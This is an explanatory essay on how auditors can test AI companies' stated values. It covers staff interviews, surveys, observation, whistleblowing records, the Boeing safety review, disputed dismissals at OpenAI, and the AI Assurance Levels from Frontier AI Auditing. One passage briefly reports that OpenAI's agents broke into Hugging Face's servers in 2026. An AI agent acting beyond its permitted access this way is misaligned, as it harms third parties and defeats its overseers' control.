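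Academic researchers often recruit differently. For *Towards Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. They sent out an open call and then asked participants to recommend others. This is a reasonable way to collect a range of views, though the researchers concede the method may have narrowed that range. An auditor who recruited this way would hear mostly from people who already care about ethics and from the people they recommend.

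Interviewing engineers before managers lets the auditor ask the head of product about a specific delay that an engineer described. The auditor should interview people one at a time, since few employees will describe an argument with their manager while the manager is listening.

### Asking about the last time

People will say yes if an interviewer asks, "Do you take fairness seriously?" That question brings out what Argyris and Schön call the espoused theory, the principles people say they act on. A question about one past decision gets closer to the theory-in-use, the principles they actually act on, because the decision has a date, involved other people and may have left a file.

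"Tell me about the last time" works better than "tell me about a time", which lets people pick their best story from the past five years. The date of the last case is also useful to the auditor. If a fairness problem last changed a release two years and 80 releases ago, that suggests such changes are rare.

The auditor can start an interview without mentioning fairness, for example by asking what delayed the most recent late release. If fairness matters in the team's daily work, somebody will probably bring it up. Sanderson and colleagues sent each participant a summary of eight ethical principles beforehand and asked them to pick the three or four most relevant to their work. This focused the discussion, but in an audit people would learn from it which words to use.

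The answers below are as invented as the team:

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Record to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a worry about applicants last change a release? | "We think about applicants all the time." | "September. The gap for over-40s was 7 points, so we retrained the model and went out six days late." | The test log, the planned release date and the change to the model |
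| Who objected? | "We're a very aligned team." | "Sales. They'd promised the customer Friday and they were furious." | That week's messages between sales and engineering |
| What did it cost? | "Fairness and quality go together, so nothing really." | "We gave the customer a free month." | The invoice |
| When did you last release something you weren't happy with? | "That wouldn't happen here." | "Release 17. We'd tested it on 60 older applicants and I said that wasn't enough." | The results file and review notes for release 17 |
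| What would you do if the test failed tomorrow? | "I'd escalate it through the appropriate channels." | "I'd message the build engineer, who can stop the release. I did that in June." | The June message, and the list of people who can stop a release |

Each strong answer makes a claim that could turn out to be false. The answer about release 17 embarrasses the team, but it is better evidence that someone cares about applicants than a claim that nothing ever goes wrong. A vague answer may only mean that the person is nervous or joined last month, so the auditor should ask for an example at least twice before treating the answer as weak.

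Both kinds of answer appear in the Australian interviews. One researcher said, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit", which nobody could check. Another recalled cases in which the team had chosen a slightly less accurate model because its reasoning was easier to explain to users. Because that answer describes a specific trade-off, an auditor could ask which model the team chose and look for test results for it and the more accurate alternative.

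People also slip easily from describing what they do to describing what they would like to do. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry and sorted the practices they described into common, emerging and hoped-for. An auditor should sort every answer the same way. "We compare results by age" could describe a current practice or a plan, and asking "When did you last do that?" usually shows which.

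Nine versions initially showed a large gap last year, and the reviewers approved one of them with the gap still there. The auditors should ask everyone they interview why. If four people give four different answers, the team probably never agreed on a reason. Two auditors should read the interview notes separately before comparing conclusions, much as the three Australian interviewers did with their transcripts, because an auditor who liked an engineer may remember the answers as better than they were.

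### Why auditors don't stop at asking

Under the PCAOB rule on inquiry, answers from staff are never enough on their own, even when the staff are honest and well informed. An engineer may describe the release review exactly as the handbook does, without knowing that colleagues skip it on busy weeks. The head of product may have a bonus that depends on the audit, and can sound just as confident as the engineer.

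The Center for Audit Quality applies the same rule to managers, whose word alone is not sufficient evidence about a review. The SEC's statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* gives "only performing inquiries" as an example of an inadequate response to the risk of fraud. (The SEC regulates American securities markets.)

The auditor needs to pair each important answer with evidence that the speaker did not produce. The PCAOB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than through someone else. If the head of product says the September release waited six days because of a fairness problem, the auditor can read the test log and ask the customer to confirm in writing when the new version arrived.

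Suppose the customer replies that it arrived on the original date. The standard then requires the auditor to do further work to resolve the conflict between the two accounts, and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. If the head of product was wrong about September, the auditor should recheck anything else that rests on their memory.

This rule is harder to apply to values than to accounts, because an idea that a team rejected may have left no record. Suppose three people in the invented team, interviewed separately on the same morning, each recall that the support worker objected to marking down applicants with gaps in their employment history. Their accounts are more convincing than one person's claim, although they may have retold the story to one another many times. The auditor can report what they said and that no record supports it, but should not conclude that the team's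 review gate works.

### What researchers have learned by asking

Research on responsible AI in companies also relies heavily on asking people about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops, often combined with interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry (questioning people while watching them work), and two used controlled experiments.

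The studies show a clear change over time. Before about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness had nothing to do with their work, or that they had never tested for it. Those who had tested often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many more have described established procedures, and companies have created jobs in AI ethics and responsible AI. In one study, Vaast interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

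But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said they had to fit their tests into product teams' timetables, which left time for only a superficial check. Leaders also resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, meaning that people recognise an issue as real and important, from attitude, meaning how much they value it when it competes with something like speed. An auditor who finds that everyone in the invented team can explain the fairness principle has established only awareness. Engineers who know the principle but don't put it first are not necessarily hypocrites. The review cites a survey by Jakesch and others in which AI practitioners tended to rank fairness above performance. They may have meant it, but many engineers don't set their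 own deadlines. An auditor should therefore ask what the engineers care about and who chose the release date.

Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and only 9 of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. A larger problem is that some of the growth in awareness could come from people learning what researchers want to hear. The new jobs and procedures are harder to explain that way, because they leave evidence outside the interview. The complaints about priority are also fairly credible, because employees have little to gain from making their employer look bad. However, people who work on responsible AI have a reason to say it needs more money.

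Some earlier studies help explain why the gap persists. Rakova and colleagues found that practitioners most commonly struggled with a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives and decision-makers who reacted only to outside pressure. One recommendation, from a workshop on the early findings, was to give people at several levels veto power. The auditor of the invented team could ask each engineer whether they can stop a release themselves and when they last tried.

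Ali and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), found companies where policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled, in Meyer and Rowan's sense. The people responsible for AI ethics had little formal authority and relied on personal influence, while their companies judged success by how products performed. They could face considerable personal risk if they pressed an issue, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

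If everyone in the invented team names the same engineer when asked who objects to things, the team's fairness may depend on that one person. The auditor can check this by looking at what the team released while the engineer was on holiday.

### What a staff survey can add

A survey reaches more people than an auditor could interview, and lets them answer anonymously. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives surveys a small role in the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture" in managing systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. One of the code's seven example indicators of such a culture is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the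 company's safety framework.

The code therefore offers a survey as one possible sign of a healthy culture but does not require one, and the code itself is voluntary. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have obligations of this kind, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The invented team would not be among them, though it could still run a survey.

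The code's indicator that employees feel comfortable raising concerns does not specify how many employees must reply to a survey, how many must feel comfortable or who should run it. Comfort is also odd to measure by itself, because people who have never raised a concern may feel comfortable about doing so. Another indicator in the code, that staff actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on what they report, is closer to behaviour. A survey can cover this by asking about events: "In the past 12 months, did you have a concern about how the tool treats applicants? Did you tell anyone? Did anything change?"

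Low response rates can make survey results very unreliable. Suppose 8 of the invented team's 12 members reply, and 7 of them say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company could report this as 88%. If the four who did not reply are all uncomfortable, the true figure is 58%. If they are all comfortable, it is 92%. People who distrust the company have a good reason to ignore its survey, so the lower figure deserves attention. The company should report the number of replies beside every percentage. It should also be careful about chasing the missing four, because a personal reminder may make them doubt that the survey is anonymous.

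Anonymity makes it safer to be candid, but it is hard to keep answers anonymous on a team of 12. A breakdown by job would identify the team's only designer, and a written comment about release 17 would point to the few people who worked on it. Comparing two surveys can also expose someone's answer. If 9 of 12 people are comfortable in April, one engineer leaves in May and 9 of 11 are comfortable in June, everyone can guess what the engineer answered. Companies often withhold results for groups below a minimum size, which would rule out most breakdowns of a team this small. The auditor would usually do better to interview all 12.

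In a larger company, a method called randomised response can protect people even from whoever runs the survey. Each employee privately flips a coin before answering the question "Have you kept quiet about a safety concern this year?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from the coin. In a company of 200, about 100 people will say yes because of the coin. If 130 say yes in total, about 30 of the 100 honest answers were yes, so roughly 30% of staff have kept quiet.

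The method makes the estimate less precise. With 200 people, the margin of error around that 30% is about 13 percentage points either way. With 12 people, it would be more than 50 points, making the estimate worthless. Any anonymous method also prevents the auditor from asking follow-up questions, so the survey should end with a private way to contact the auditor.

### The review of Boeing's safety culture

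A US review of the aircraft maker Boeing combined documents, surveys and interviews on a large scale. In 2020, after two fatal accidents involving Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, Congress required an expert panel to examine, among other things, how effectively Boeing had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities". The panel included officials of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and representatives of airlines, labour unions and other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

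The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had conducted. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees worked at every level, from the production line to the board. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

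Boeing's written procedures for managing safety matched the international framework, and its 2022 policy included the phrase "we make safety our top priority". But in the interviews and union surveys, many employees did not show that they knew about the company's safety-culture programme or its purpose. Boeing tracked how many people completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned.

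The clearest contradiction concerned engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them under new supervisors to protect their independence. Some told the panel that they had little or no contact with these supervisors and still reported to the old ones, which an auditor could not have learned from the new organisation chart alone.

Boeing's main safety document also named an online portal, Speak Up, as a preferred way to report concerns. Employees told the panel they doubted its anonymity and would rather tell their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. Counting reports in the portal would therefore have missed many concerns.

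The documents did not all support Boeing's account. Some written procedures still described the old organisation. The panel also calculated from Boeing's notice to shareholders that product safety made up only about 4% of the 2022 annual incentive award. It found no objective evidence in the documents, surveys or interviews of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's description.

The study's panel already knew what people had said in the interviews when it wrote the criteria for judging their answers. Several of the study's findings also refer only to "many" or "some" employees, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from 10 people or 100. An auditor can avoid both problems by writing the criteria before the interviews and counting the answers.

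Boeing promised to learn from the findings, and its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged employees to speak up. That addresses only part of the problem, because the panel also found that people who reported a concern did not consistently learn what happened to it. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

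### Coaching, fear and the wish to please

Some of the Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel does not report what the lawyers told them. In a briefing, lawyers may only explain the process and remind people to tell the truth, but they can also teach them what to say. An auditor should start by asking each person who has talked to them about the interview and what they received in writing. If several people in the invented team say that "fairness is embedded in our release lifecycle", they probably got the phrase from the same place.

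Coaching works best on predictable questions, so the auditor can choose three releases on the morning of the interviews and ask about each one, including what happened the day after, who was away and what people argued about. A coached employee can repeat the policy but will struggle to invent details that also match the logs. Holding all the interviews within two days leaves less time for people to pass on the questions.

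An engineer who criticises a release may worry, perhaps with good reason, about losing a promotion. Interviewing all 12 members of the team gives some protection, because nobody stands out for having talked. People may also speak more freely by video from home than in a glass-walled meeting room next to the head of product.

The auditor should tell interviewees that confidentiality has limits. In a team this small, colleagues may recognise a story even without a name, so the auditor can offer to show each person how the report will use what they said. Former employees usually have less to fear, but some have a grudge, so the auditor should check their accounts as carefully as anyone else's. It also helps to ask "What would happen to somebody who held up a release?", which lets people describe the team without admitting anything about themselves.

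The wish to please is harder to notice because the interview feels friendly. An engineer who knows the auditor is interested in fairness will look for examples of it and may name it as the reason for a delay that had several causes. "What decided the release date?" is therefore a better question than "How did fairness affect the release date?" The auditor can also mix in questions about security and accuracy, and should react the same way to good and bad news.

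An auditor can also ask about a procedure that doesn't exist, such as a monthly panel of job applicants. Anyone who calls the panel very useful has probably been generous in other answers too. This is a small deception, and people who discover it may stop talking, so I would use it only where the answers already seem suspiciously smooth.

### Watching the work

Observation depends less on people's memory. Wu argues that interviews take developers out of the settings where they make decisions, and that technical documents tend to leave out the false starts. Wu proposes borrowing the method of sociologists and anthropologists who spent long periods in scientific laboratories, recording how researchers arrived at their results.

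From October to December 2023, Wu studied the AI lab of a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats from small and developing states. The lab was building a system to transcribe conference sessions, summarise them and answer questions about them through a chatbot. Wu travelled twice to Belgrade, where the lab is based, joined meetings in person and online, interviewed staff and looked at some of the code. Wu recorded what people said and did separately from personal reflections. Wu uses three episodes to argue that the outlooks of developers and other staff shaped how the system worked and what it was supposed to do.

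In the invented team, an entry in the "ethnographic audit trail" that Wu proposes might read:

> 9 June, 11.15, planning meeting. *Observation:* An engineer suggests lowering the score of applicants with gaps in their employment history. The support worker says many of them will be parents. The head of product says "park it" and moves on. Nobody takes notes. *Reflection:* The objection seemed to settle the matter, but the meeting was also running late.

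This entry records a rejected idea that would never appear in the code. Because it keeps the two kinds of note separate, a reader can rely on the observation and still disagree about why the idea was rejected.

An observer who spent two days a week with the hypothetical team for three months would need 26 days for watching and perhaps another 26 for writing up, while interviewing everyone would take two or three days. In those three months the team would publish about 10 of its 40 yearly releases, and only about two of them would first show a large gap. The observer would be absent three days out of five and could easily miss the conversations about both.

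The notes could do harm. A manager might use them to judge employees, or a rejected applicant's lawyer might demand them in court, so the company would have to decide beforehand who may read them. If the engineers didn't trust that decision, they could move their arguments to a private chat. People also tend to behave better when someone is watching. This may wear off as they get used to the observer, but by then the observer may have grown fond of the team and stopped noticing what it takes for granted.

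Wu's study covers one lab in a non-profit organisation, which may face less commercial pressure than a company selling a hiring tool. It gives good reason to think that an observer can find details missing from the records, but it did not compare an audit trail with an ordinary audit to see which caught more problems. Deng and colleagues also call for more long-term observation, and say that access to companies is a significant constraint.

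The auditor can save time by watching only the occasions when fairness is likely to conflict with other goals, such as release reviews, meetings that set deadlines and the day after a failed test. The auditor can then compare those occasions with records from before the observation began. If reviewers used to approve a retrained model in ten minutes and now take fifty, the older records are the better guide to how they normally work.

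## Reading complaints, dissent and dismissals as evidence

Suppose the support worker in the invented example objects to a release that the head of product has promised to a customer. The company can delay the release and annoy the customer, or ignore the objection and risk a complaint to someone outside the company. Since either decision may harm the company, the one it makes is better evidence of its values than a statement about fairness.

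A good record on dissent is also harder to fake than minutes, which a company can write for a meeting that never happened. The company would need a real employee who objected and whose career then went well for years, and that employee could contradict the story at any time. People who object are sometimes wrong, so the auditor should check whether someone competent and independent investigated the objection, even if the company rejected it.

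### What to ask for

Many companies have a whistleblowing channel, which lets employees report wrongdoing without going through their manager, often anonymously. An auditor should ask for:

- the reporting policy, including earlier versions
- the number of reports each year, and how long each open report has been waiting
- the outcome of each report, and who investigated it
- the later careers of the people who reported
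- the agreements that departing employees sign

A company's reporting policy shows which complaints its figures leave out. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Employees can use it to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, and can do so anonymously through an outside service. It does not cover every kind of misconduct or illegality, and Anthropic said that other policies, unpublished at the time, covered the rest. Someone who counted only the reports made under this policy could therefore miss a complaint about discrimination. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

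The auditor should read the reporting policy itself, because a company's answer to a questionnaire may describe only a plan. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered "yes" when asked whether it had commissioned outside tests of a model, but explained that it intended to share the model with outside organisations. A company could likewise answer "yes" about a reporting policy it has not finished writing.

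Average closing times can hide the worst cases. A company may truthfully say that it closes reports in 12 days on average while two reports about a senior manager have been open for 300 days, because the average includes only closed reports.

The later careers of employees who report concerns are worth checking, even when nobody alleges retaliation. In an invented company of 400 people, 20 employees reported a concern last year, and 8 of them (40%) left within 12 months. Of the other 380, 57 (15%) left. If the true rate for those who reported were also 15%, the probability of 8 or more leaving would be below 1%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but retaliation isn't the only alternative, since unhappy employees may be more likely both to complain and to leave. The auditor should compare appraisals and pay before and after each report, and ask those who left why they did. A team of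 12 is too small for statistics, so the auditor has to read each case.

### When nobody reports anything

A reporting channel with no reports may mean there was nothing to report, people raised problems in another way, or they didn't trust the channel. The auditor needs evidence of problems from another source to tell which explanation is right.

Suppose 60 employees of the invented 400-person company say in an anonymous survey that they had a serious concern last year, but the channel received no reports. If each had even a 10% chance of using it, the chance of no reports would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, so almost nobody with a concern was willing or able to use the channel. They may have told their managers instead, as many Boeing employees preferred to do.

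Other records can help explain why a channel has received no reports of safety problems. If employees use it to report expenses fraud, they know it exists and trust it for some purposes. If departing employees describe problems in exit interviews that nobody reported earlier, fear is a more likely explanation. With a director's agreement, the auditor can also submit a test report and see how long a reply takes.

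A rise in complaints can be a good sign. If the number goes from 2 to 15 in the year after a company introduces anonymous reporting, people may have started to trust the reporting system. To test this, the auditor can check how many of the 15 concern events from before the change.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over this equity. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told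 most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, and said it was removing the clause from its standard exit papers.

In *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*, the two members of Congress later pointed to a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions, and asked about the company's whistleblower protections.

The withdrawal counts in OpenAI's favour, though it came only after the press found out about the clause. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, it could have kept former employees quiet, because they could not be sure they would keep their equity if they spoke. Their silence before May 2024 was therefore very weak evidence that they were content.

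An auditor should read every version of the exit agreement and ask some former employees what they signed, since a manager may have added terms for one person. The company should give those former employees written permission to speak to the auditor. If it refuses, the auditor should report the refusal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

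OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak makes that link, and says OpenAI gave him the reason orally.

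Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in separate posts and in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also denied leaking information to the press.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had senior support, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
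| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

The next day OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the three had broken "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

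Outsiders cannot settle who is right. The company may have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and the researchers have their reputations to protect. But an auditor with access to company records could settle parts of the dispute. OpenAI says the policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". Dated copies would show what the policies were when Korbak wrote to METR. IT records could confirm when Wang asked for access to the executive's email to be removed.

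The auditor should also find out how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar information. If it dismissed them too, that would support its account. If it gave only a warning to colleagues who had never raised a safety concern, the three may have lost their jobs for another reason, even if they broke a rule.

Even a justified dismissal can frighten the people who remain. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An auditor could compare how often OpenAI's staff raised concerns and contacted outside evaluators in the months before and after the dismissal.

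Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. They say they have worked inside a leading AI lab and help AI whistleblowers, and Koch founded AIWI, so they are experienced but hardly neutral. They point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord on working with outside evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it could be a coincidence if an unrelated investigation had just ended.

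In a similar earlier case, Leopold Aschenbrenner said he received an official warning for sharing a security memo with OpenAI's board, according to *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi. He said the company later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that his concerns did not lead to his departure. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, but a board should want to see the files on both.

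### Employees who speak to outsiders

Some employees take their concerns to a journalist. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

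An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that employees are worried.

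Two dozen sources are much better evidence than one, particularly if they risked their jobs to talk. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence that serious disagreement exists inside both companies, but weak evidence of how common it is. An anonymous staff survey could measure how common it is. An assessor can also check the companies' replies, for example by comparing the original training schedule with the actual one and finding out who asked for the delay.

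Other employees resign first. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Giving up a well-paid job suggests that someone is sincere, but they may still be wrong.

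A resignation is most useful to an auditor when it comes with a specific claim. *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post about departures in 2024, recounts that Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, said the company had failed to give the team the computing power it had publicly promised. An auditor could check this claim against OpenAI's records of computing use, whatever Leike's reasons for leaving.

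### Companies that report their own breaches

In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its scaling policy during the first year:

- It completed a set of model evaluations three days late.
- It changed the tasks in one evaluation without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they might have underestimated what it could do.
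- It had not designed the evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

These admissions show that someone at Anthropic compared the rules with what people did, and that the company was willing to publish the result. Companies have little reason to invent their own failures, so the four cases probably happened. There may have been others, and the judgment that all four posed "minimal risk" was Anthropic's own. Admitting that a test was three days late does the company little harm. The third admission is more serious because it affects how far anyone can rely on the results.

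Anthropic then changed the policy to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that rushed evaluations were worse. That may well be right, but a company that relaxes a rule after each breach will report fewer breaches without behaving any differently, so an auditor should also check later results against the old rule.

An auditor can estimate how complete a team's list of its own breaches is by searching independently. Suppose a team reports 4 breaches of its commitments, and an auditor who hasn't seen the list finds 6, of which 3 are also on it. The team found half of the auditor's 6, so its 4 are probably about half of the total. That suggests about 8 breaches, including one that neither found. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and probably too low, because both sides tend to find the obvious cases.

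A list of breaches also leaves out promises that the company has withdrawn. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define detailed "warning sign evaluations" before it trained models above a certain risk level, and that the later policy did not include them. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy at any time, and said that the chief executive and another officer propose changes and the board approves them. Even with that process, readers have to compare versions to notice that a promise has been withdrawn. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023.

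### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models, gives some employees a right to a reporting channel. They can use it anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. According to the California Legislature's summary, employees who successfully sue over a violation of their protections can recover their lawyers' fees.

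*California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the other duties. Employers must tell all employees about their rights, and each year send them a written notice and have them acknowledge it. They must also give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and give officers and directors quarterly summaries.

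These duties create records that an auditor can trace. A report made on 3 March should lead to an update by early April and an entry in the next quarterly summary. If the entry is missing, either the process failed or someone kept the report from the directors.

Outsiders will see much less, because the law exempts these employees' reports from public records requests, as the California Legislature notes. The exemption protects employees who report, but it also prevents buyers and journalists from reading the complaints.

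In the opinion piece *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure channel and the duty to remind employees of their rights, but considers the protections inadequate. Their scope is narrow, because only the largest developers have to provide the anonymous channel, and only for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. The support worker in the invented team could not use the law to complain that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants. The company could still adopt the monthly update voluntarily, which would take the head of product a few minutes.

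## Bringing in outside assessors

The company behind the hypothetical hiring tool could ask one of its own employees to match releases to records, test the review gate and interview the team. A careful buyer might still doubt the findings, because the employee and the head of product probably answer to the same managing director. An outside assessor doesn't rely on the company for promotion but depends on it in other ways. The company usually pays the fee, decides which files and people the assessor may see, and often has a say in what gets published. These terms largely determine how much weight the assessor's opinion deserves.

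### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies start with certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization, which co-wrote the standard, does not certify companies, so they pay separate certification bodies to audit them against it.

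The company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, sets objectives, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify each one it leaves out. It must also audit the management system internally and have senior managers review it. The certification auditors usually work in two stages. They first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. Later, they return and use interviews and samples of records to check whether people do what the documents require. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

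This is better than a questionnaire, because the auditors check how a process operates as well as how it is designed. For example, a competent auditor who asked for the latest scores from the invented team's quarterly check of rejected applications would learn that nobody had ever done the check. The auditor would record a nonconformity (a failure to meet the standard or the company's own rules), and the company would have to deal with it.

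But the certificate covers the management system, not the hiring tool. The standard requires a company to set objectives for responsible AI, but it does not set a maximum gap between men and women. The invented company could accept a gap of 20 points, record its reasons, review the decision every year and, in principle, keep its certificate. The auditors would not need to check whether anyone on the team cares about applicants. Kim and colleagues class ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. Certification adds an outside check that the company does so.

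A buyer should read the scope on the certificate. The scope might cover the department that develops the tool but not the one that switches on automatic rejection for customers. The buyer can also ask for the list of controls the company left out and the nonconformities from the last audit. Companies can keep both private, so a buyer may have to require them in the contract.

Some newer schemes test the product too. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA and the firm AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's controls in areas such as security, with a certificate that requires quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing reduces the risk that the certificate describes an outdated version of the product, though somebody still has to choose what to test.

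### Auditing the company as well as its models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts should use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models, and to compare those companies' practices with the relevant standards. The scheme is more ambitious than the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, which Miles Brundage also led. Several of the 48 contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in the demand for this work.

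The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because looking only at a model invites what it calls an "abstraction error", or judging the whole by one part. Risk comes from how software, hardware and governance interact, even when a company uses a model only internally. In the invented example, a fairness test of release 40 may be accurate, but it can't show that any of three engineers could publish release 41 without approval.

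Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to receive governance records and interview staff, as well as examine the models and their training. They also list records of how a company allocates computing power. Records of this kind could show whether Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI was justified.

How much an auditor sees should depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this explicit:

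| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly judge particular systems | Recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
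| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, with the full range of systems, processes and risks in view | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are useful because two auditors can report the same finding on very different evidence. "We found no release without a fairness review" is a weak statement about the invented team if the auditor worked from the team's own list of releases, and a much stronger one if the auditor got the list from customers and then read the minutes. To reach something like AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the team kept a second, private set of minutes. No frontier auditor can yet do the equivalent, so even a good audit today rests partly on trust.

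Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when one of them stops being true. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so occasional thorough assessments may be enough for them, but a new release or a serious incident should prompt another look. A favourable finding about the invented team's reviewers might assume that the same three people remain on the panel. If the lawyer left in June, readers would know to stop relying on that finding.

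The auditors, not the company, should be able to choose the measures and criteria. An assessor of the invented team could then insist on comparing qualified men and women, instead of confirming that the ratio of shortlisting rates was 0.80. The company would still get a chance to correct factual errors.

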